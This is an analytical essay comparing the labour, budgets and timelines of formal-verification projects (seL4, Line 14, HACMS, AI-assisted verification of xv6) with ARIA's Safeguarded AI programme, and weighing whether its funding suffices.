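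The trusted computing base can be wrong as well. Two of the 13 bugs Kaashoek and Zeldovich found were outside xv6, one in the official RISC-V model and one in the tool that translates it into Lean. They also ran 77 tests to compare their model of the computer with an emulator and real chips, and found 35 differences. Most were harmless, but they had modeled the disk as always carrying out requests in order, and real disks may not. Later testing of lean-zip revealed a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs and a flaw in lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified.

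Flaws in a proof checker itself are rarer, but AI may make them more dangerous. A person who accidentally produces a false proof will probably notice the error, while an agent may treat the proof as a success. Agents are also more likely to encounter a flaw when they make as many attempts as the xv6 agents, which ran more than half a million commands. Checking important proofs with several independent kernels is a cheap precaution.

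It is still uncertain whether AI can verify much larger programs, though less so than in 2025. AI has handled xv6, which is as intricate as seL4 but less than a tenth the size of Line 14's safety software. If labour grows faster than the specification, as it did for seL4, a much larger system could need many more of the design decisions that agents handled badly.

AI can help with specifications to some extent. Kaashoek and Zeldovich sometimes asked an agent to prove a rough draft that they expected to fail, because the point where the proof failed showed what was missing. They also had agents criticise one another's designs. After about ten rounds of criticism over a few hours, an agent finished in two hours a proof that it had failed to complete in two days. These methods work when people know roughly what they want to prove, but they don't help with a property that nobody knows how to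 state, such as a chatbot never giving harmful advice.

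## How do today's budgets and deadlines compare with the earlier ones?

One cybersecurity team in Safeguarded AI gets about as much money as repeating seL4 would cost at today's British university rates. But the team supplies at most about a fifth of the labour that seL4 took and has less than a third of the time. ARIA is counting on AI to make up the difference. Whether that works depends largely on what the team chooses to verify.

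### The projects side by side

| Project | Person-years | Money at today's prices | Time to first result |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 23 to 31 | £2.6m to £5.1m | 4¼ years |
| Line 14, proof tool and interactive proof only | 16 to 51 | £2.7m to £6.2m | 3 years from the decision to use B, 9 from the first tool project |
| HACMS | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 16 months |
| Safeguarded AI | 130 to 380 | £59m | About 2⅓ years, as planned |
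| One of its cybersecurity teams | 1.7 to 5 | £2.5m to £3.5m | 8 weeks, as planned |

For seL4, the low case covers the kernel and its first proof, and the high case adds the later proofs. The cost is the labour multiplied by £115,000 to £165,000, the range for a British university researcher.

Line 14 needs more guesswork because nobody has published the total labour. The low case takes Abrial's seven person-months of interactive proof and adds the €3m spent on the proof tool, about £2.6m, without correcting for inflation. The high case allows ten times as much proof work and assumes that prices have doubled since the 1990s:

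low: £2.6m ÷ £165,000 + 0.6 = 16 person-years

high: £5.2m ÷ £115,000 + 6 = 51 person-years

Neither case includes the work of designing and programming the system, so Line 14 cost more than the table suggests.

The projects achieved different things in the times listed in the last column. After four and a quarter years, the seL4 team had proved that the whole kernel does what its specification describes. After 16 months, the HACMS researchers had a quadcopter that attackers couldn't break into, but they had proved much less about each line of its software. ARIA's teams were due to start their first eight-week cycle on 1 September 2026 and finish it in late October, with whatever they could write and verify in six weeks.

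### From pounds to person-years

Assume that a person-year costs £150,000, towards the upper end of the university range. Then Safeguarded AI's budget comes to:

£59m ÷ £150,000 = 393 person-years

That would be about 17 times the labour that went into seL4 and its first proof. This estimate is too high because it assumes ARIA spends nothing on computing and pays nobody more than a university would.

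ARIA's expected headcount gives a better estimate for the cybersecurity teams. ARIA's eight projects may include the red team, which would leave seven teams building software.

| Building teams | Two people each for 10 months | Four people each for 15 months |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.7 person-years | 5 person-years |
| Seven | 12 | 35 |
| Eight | 13 | 40 |

The number of teams may rise, because in November 2026 ARIA was still inviting proposals and expected to fund a small number of them. Teams that start late will have less time, so each would add only a few person-years.

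At £150,000 a person-year, the £20m for cybersecurity would pay for 133 person-years, but the teams supply 12 to 40. Computing accounts for much of the gap. It could cost a team up to £1.4m, which is 40% of the largest grant and 56% of the smallest, and more than a hundred times the rough estimate of $17,000 for the AI models that verified xv6. The teams therefore have far more computing than the two researchers who verified xv6 needed, but only a few times as much human labour.

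The other £39m pays mainly for theory, tools and the early projects. If its recipients cost as much as a cybersecurity team of four, about £320,000 a person-year, it would pay for 122 person-years. At the lowest university rate it would pay for 339. Adding the cybersecurity teams gives the range in the first table:

low: 12 + 122 = 134 person-years

high: 40 + 339 = 379 person-years

ARIA's programme has roughly 6 to 17 times the labour of seL4, but it spreads that labour across many more projects. The seL4 team put an average of five people on one kernel for more than four years. ARIA has divided its money among 22 theory projects, several tooling teams, nine early application teams and eight cybersecurity projects.

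### A program ten times the size of seL4

Suppose a cybersecurity team wants to prove functional correctness for a program ten times the size of seL4. That would be about 87,000 lines, almost exactly as long as Line 14's safety software. (This counts only the C code. According to Trustworthy Systems, the kernel also has 600 lines of assembly code.)

Klein put the proof work specific to the kernel at about 12 person-years. The nine or so person-years spent on tools don't count here, because a new team can use tools that already exist. If effort grows in proportion to size, the larger program needs:

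12 × 10 = 120 person-years

A team of two to four people supplies 2.5 to 5 person-years of work in 15 months, so AI would have to reduce the labour required by a factor of 24 to 48.

Effort probably grows faster than that. On seL4, the length of the code grew in proportion to the length of the specification, and there is some evidence that proof effort grew with the square of the specification. The sum then becomes:

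person-years = 12 × 10^p

where p is 1 if effort grows in proportion to size and 2 if it grows with the square.

| p | Person-years by hand | Reduction that one team needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 24 to 48 times |
| 1.5 | 380 | 76 to 152 times |
| 2 | 1,200 | 240 to 480 times |

Verifying xv6 took about an eleventh of the labour of seL4's kernel-specific proof. Even a team of four would need a reduction more than twice as large as that, and nobody has come near a 240-fold reduction on a comparable system.

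Another estimate starts from xv6, whose 6,657 lines took just under one person-year at most to verify. At that pace, a team with 2.5 to 5 person-years could verify about 17,000 to 33,000 lines if effort grew in proportion to size. If effort grew with the square of size, the team could verify only about 11,000 to 15,000. Either result would be impressive for 15 months but well short of 87,000 lines. The teams also have to write their software, answer the red team's reports and find users, so they can't spend all their time on proof.

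The estimate changes a great deal if the program divides into parts. With effort growing as the square, n equal parts would need:

person-years = 1,200 ÷ n

Splitting the program into ten parts the size of seL4 brings the total back to 120. Splitting it into a hundred parts of 870 lines each brings the total down to 12, plus the work of proving that the parts fit together. This assumes the program is less interconnected than seL4.

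Choosing a suitable target can save as much labour as AI has saved so far. At seL4's rate, Line 14's 86,000 lines would have needed about 120 person-years of proof. The engineers probably needed between 0.6 and six person-years for the interactive part, 20 to 200 times less, and they did it in the 1990s without AI. Their program was of a simpler kind, was divided into 1,150 small components and had a specification close to the code.

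A team can also arrange a system so that most of it needs no proof. Klein describes a switch that connects one computer terminal to either of two secret networks but must never let information pass between them. Handling network traffic takes a whole copy of Linux, with around a million lines of code. When the user changes networks, a small manager program shuts that copy down, clears the network cards and starts a fresh copy that can reach only the new network. Linux can then be as faulty or hostile as it likes, since no copy ever has access to both networks. Only the manager needs a proof, and it has about 2,000 lines of C. At seL4's rate that would take about three person-years, so a single ARIA team could do it even by hand. (The Australian group had built the switch but had not finished proving it secure.)

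All these calculations require the size of a specification, or at least of the code it describes. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice has neither, because nobody has written a specification for it. One could guess how many person-years the work would take, but no earlier project would support the guess.

The cost of proving even a precise statement can be impossible to estimate. Klein and colleagues note that Fermat's Last Theorem is simple to state but took centuries to prove, and that a short program could encode such a problem. They warn that novel projects are the most likely to cost more than expected, and they think estimates are possible only for kinds of software that people have verified before and whose mathematics isn't deep. ARIA's cybersecurity targets mostly meet those conditions, but its plans for power grids and clinical trials mostly don't.

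### Patience

| Project | Earlier work | Length of the main project | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | L4 kernels since the 1990s | 4¼ years | The same group, with Australian public money and later DARPA's |
| Line 14 | SACEM from 1982, tools from 1989 | 3 years | Hardly any, because the software didn't change |
| HACMS | seL4 and existing proof tools | 4½ years | Unclear |
| Safeguarded AI | Existing proof tools, but largely new theory | 3½ years | Not settled |

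Safeguarded AI is only slightly shorter than seL4 or HACMS, and longer than the Line 14 contract. The projects differ more in how much work came before them. By the time Matra started on Line 14, French engineers had spent 13 years learning what proof could do for railway software, and they had a working tool. ARIA is paying for the theory, the tools and the applications within the same three and a half years. The cybersecurity teams avoid most of this problem by using existing AI models and proof assistants, but they also benefit least from the new theory, which may not be ready before they finish.

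The work after a proof is finished matters as much, because the proof usually has to be revised. After completing the original seL4 proof, the Australian group measured how long the kernel could keep urgent work waiting, and found a worst case of about a second. The kernel met its specification, but the specification didn't cover timing. One cause of the delay was the scheduler, which decides which program runs next. It left programs in its queue even when they weren't ready to run, and might have to remove a great many of them at once. The group redesigned the queue to hold only programs that were ready. According to *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, proving the new version correct took nine person-months, which would cost about £112,000 today at the assumed rate.

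The group didn't verify every improvement. Its fastest version of the code for passing messages between programs took 188 processor cycles, compared with 227 for the verified version. The group could have verified the faster version, but the code changes with each generation of processors and the benefit was shrinking. Even though the group had long-term funding and knew its own proof better than anyone else, it had to choose which changes were worth verifying.

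ARIA's cybersecurity grants end by 30 November 2027. If eight products each needed half a person-year of maintenance annually, maintaining them would cost £600,000 a year from then on. AI should make this cheaper, because on xv6 most repairs took minutes of human attention, but somebody still has to pay a person who understands the specification. One route that ARIA suggests is upstreaming, which means handing the code to the maintainers of the software it improves. That would work best if they were willing to maintain the proofs as well, because the proofs would otherwise go out of date with the first important change.

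### Is it enough to start a wider effort?

Ammann, the programme's director, argues in the programme thesis that the programme itself only has to produce a toolkit and some convincing examples by the end of 2027. On this view, the £59m only has to fund work that persuades others to pay for verifying the world's critical software.

About 23 person-years of work on seL4 led DARPA to pay for putting the kernel in a helicopter, and Line 14 led other railways to buy software developed with B. These results are encouraging because neither project needed anything close to £59m to get started, although both depended on earlier research.

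The cost argument has also grown stronger. In 2014 the seL4 team wrote that if verification became cheaper by another factor of two, verified software of that scale would be "cost-competitive under all circumstances". Klein and colleagues, from the same team, later put the gap at a factor of five and thought it could be closed. The reduction on xv6 is larger than either factor, at least for the labour of writing proofs.

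But low cost may not be enough. The B-method spread partly because RATP was a customer that could insist on it, and ARIA isn't such a customer. Ammann's thesis also notes that a proof's value depends on how many people are willing to act on it. A regulator who receives a proof from a supplier has to be confident that it covers the software the supplier installed and that its assumptions hold where the software runs. ARIA is funding research on how organisations can pass proofs to each other without the proofs losing their value, but the research won't oblige anyone to accept them.

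I expect the choice of examples to matter more than their number. One verified SSH server that replaced an existing one on millions of machines would support this argument better than eight programs that nobody installed.

### Is it too small, or too short?

Heiser and Klein, both from the seL4 group, come closest to this view, though neither was writing about ARIA's budget. In 2025, Heiser doubted that anyone would soon verify a truly similar kernel at much lower cost. Years earlier, Klein wrote that proving functional correctness appeared infeasible for systems with millions of lines of code, even well-structured code.

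Kaashoek and Zeldovich's work on xv6 is good evidence against Heiser's prediction, unless one insists that xv6 isn't similar enough. Klein's point about size is harder to dismiss. A million lines is 115 times the size of seL4. Using the same 12 person-years as a starting point gives:

in proportion: 12 × 115 = 1,380 person-years

with the square: 12 × 115² = about 159,000 person-years

Safeguarded AI's £59m budget would pay for 130 to 380 person-years of work. In the first case, AI would need to reduce the labour by a factor of 4 to 11, which it has already done on a kernel. In the second, the factor would be about 420 to 1,200. Doubling the budget would only halve these factors, so if £59m is too small for a system of that size, £118m probably is too. Finding a way to divide the program into parts that people can verify separately could reduce the work a hundredfold.

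Projects that didn't finish provide a better argument for pessimism, and *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* lists several. Verisoft XT, a German project, set out to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V, which runs several operating systems on one machine. The researchers eventually gave up on that proof and demonstrated their techniques on a small, idealised version. VFiasco and Robin tried to verify kernels written in C++, and produced a precise model of much of the language but no substantial proof of a kernel. seL4 and Line 14 both succeeded, so comparing Safeguarded AI only with them makes its chances look better than they are.

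Time may be a more serious limit than money. Re-verifying seL4's reply permissions took a person-year. A team that needed a similar change halfway through a 15-month grant might have to give up its most ambitious target. Hiring more people at that point wouldn't help much, since they would first have to learn the proof.

A longer programme also delays results that people may need sooner. The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* that on 22 October 2026 governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web. A verified replacement finished in 2031 would arrive several years after people first needed it. ARIA's short cycles make sense for that reason, as long as ARIA doesn't expect each eight-week cycle to produce a system like seL4.

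Britain can evidently afford more than Safeguarded AI's £59m budget. Two days after the PHP shutdowns, the government announced an extra £120m, about twice as much, for the AI Security Institute. The institute tests AI models before companies release them, which is useful but doesn't provide proofs.

### Is the shortage one of expertise or science?

ARIA describes formal verification as too dependent on experts. In 2017, Klein and colleagues also called the need for human proof engineers the major limitation of large verifications. The terms of ARIA's grants are consistent with this, since even a team of four can pay about twice the university rate or more. Seven or eight teams would employ between 14 and 32 people. If good specialists were easy to find, ARIA would probably fund larger teams.

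Another explanation is that a few people directing many AI agents may work better than a large team. The hope in the thesis is that a small group will be able to steer and check the work of a much larger "agent fleet". The xv6 project supports this, since two people were enough. But both were experienced researchers, and they spent much of their time on design decisions that the agents handled badly. AI has reduced the need for people who can write proofs more than the need for people who can tell whether a specification is right.

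More money can relieve a shortage of experts, but slowly. ARIA could pay for training, or for companies to lend their engineers. The university courses and doctorates that produce proof engineers take longer than 15 months, so the spending would mostly benefit work that follows Safeguarded AI.

Hatfield-Dodds argues that some proposed guarantees, such as proving that a DNA machine can never make a dangerous virus, would need centuries of progress in biology. No plausible increase in ARIA's budget would make up for that missing knowledge. Our knowledge of ordinary software has gaps too, but they are much smaller. ARIA notes that manufacturers usually describe what a processor does in hundreds of pages of prose, and that ambiguities come to light when two processors behave differently. Researchers are also still working out the rules for when changes that one processor core makes to memory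 become visible to another. Money can help with these problems because people know what an answer would look like. The official model of the RISC-V processor, which the xv6 researchers used, is one such answer.

ARIA's theory projects lie somewhere in between. ARIA lists work on several different ways to describe an uncertain world, including diagrams of processes, probabilistic programs and a kind of certificate based on averages that can't rise. Trying 22 ideas is sensible if nobody knows which will succeed. It also makes a deadline less meaningful, because a theorist can't promise to discover the right foundation by September 2026 the way a programmer can promise a working parser.

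This objection is strongest against the programme's original aim of guaranteeing how AI systems behave in the world, and weakest against its current work on security software.

### Will private money do it anyway?

Dalrymple took this view of only one part of the programme, the £18m machine-learning award that ARIA cancelled. He seems to have been right, since the researchers who verified xv6 used an ordinary commercial programming agent. ARIA also says its programmes should pursue things "unlikely to be achieved" without it, and the cancelled award no longer met that test.

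The argument might also extend to the rest of the programme, because companies will probably pay for proof when it helps them sell a product. AI companies have their own reasons to train models on proofs, and some start-ups already sell AI provers. Siemens paid for better B tools once it had a series of railway contracts to use them on.

Companies' direct contributions are much smaller so far. According to the UK government, OpenAI gave £5.6m to the Alignment Project. That is less than a tenth of Safeguarded AI's budget and would fund about 37 person-years at £150,000 each. The Alignment Project also supports many kinds of research besides proof. Companies may spend far more on verification internally, but they rarely publish how much.

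Private funders are least likely to pay for software that is widely used but not sold. A verified SSH server would protect millions of machines, but a company that paid for it could collect only a small part of the benefit, since its competitors could use the server too. The same is true of public specifications, shared libraries of proofs and the maintenance of both. A company can make money from a better prover while leaving all of these to somebody else. ARIA therefore has a better case for spending public money on shared tools and specifications than on the AI models that write the proofs.
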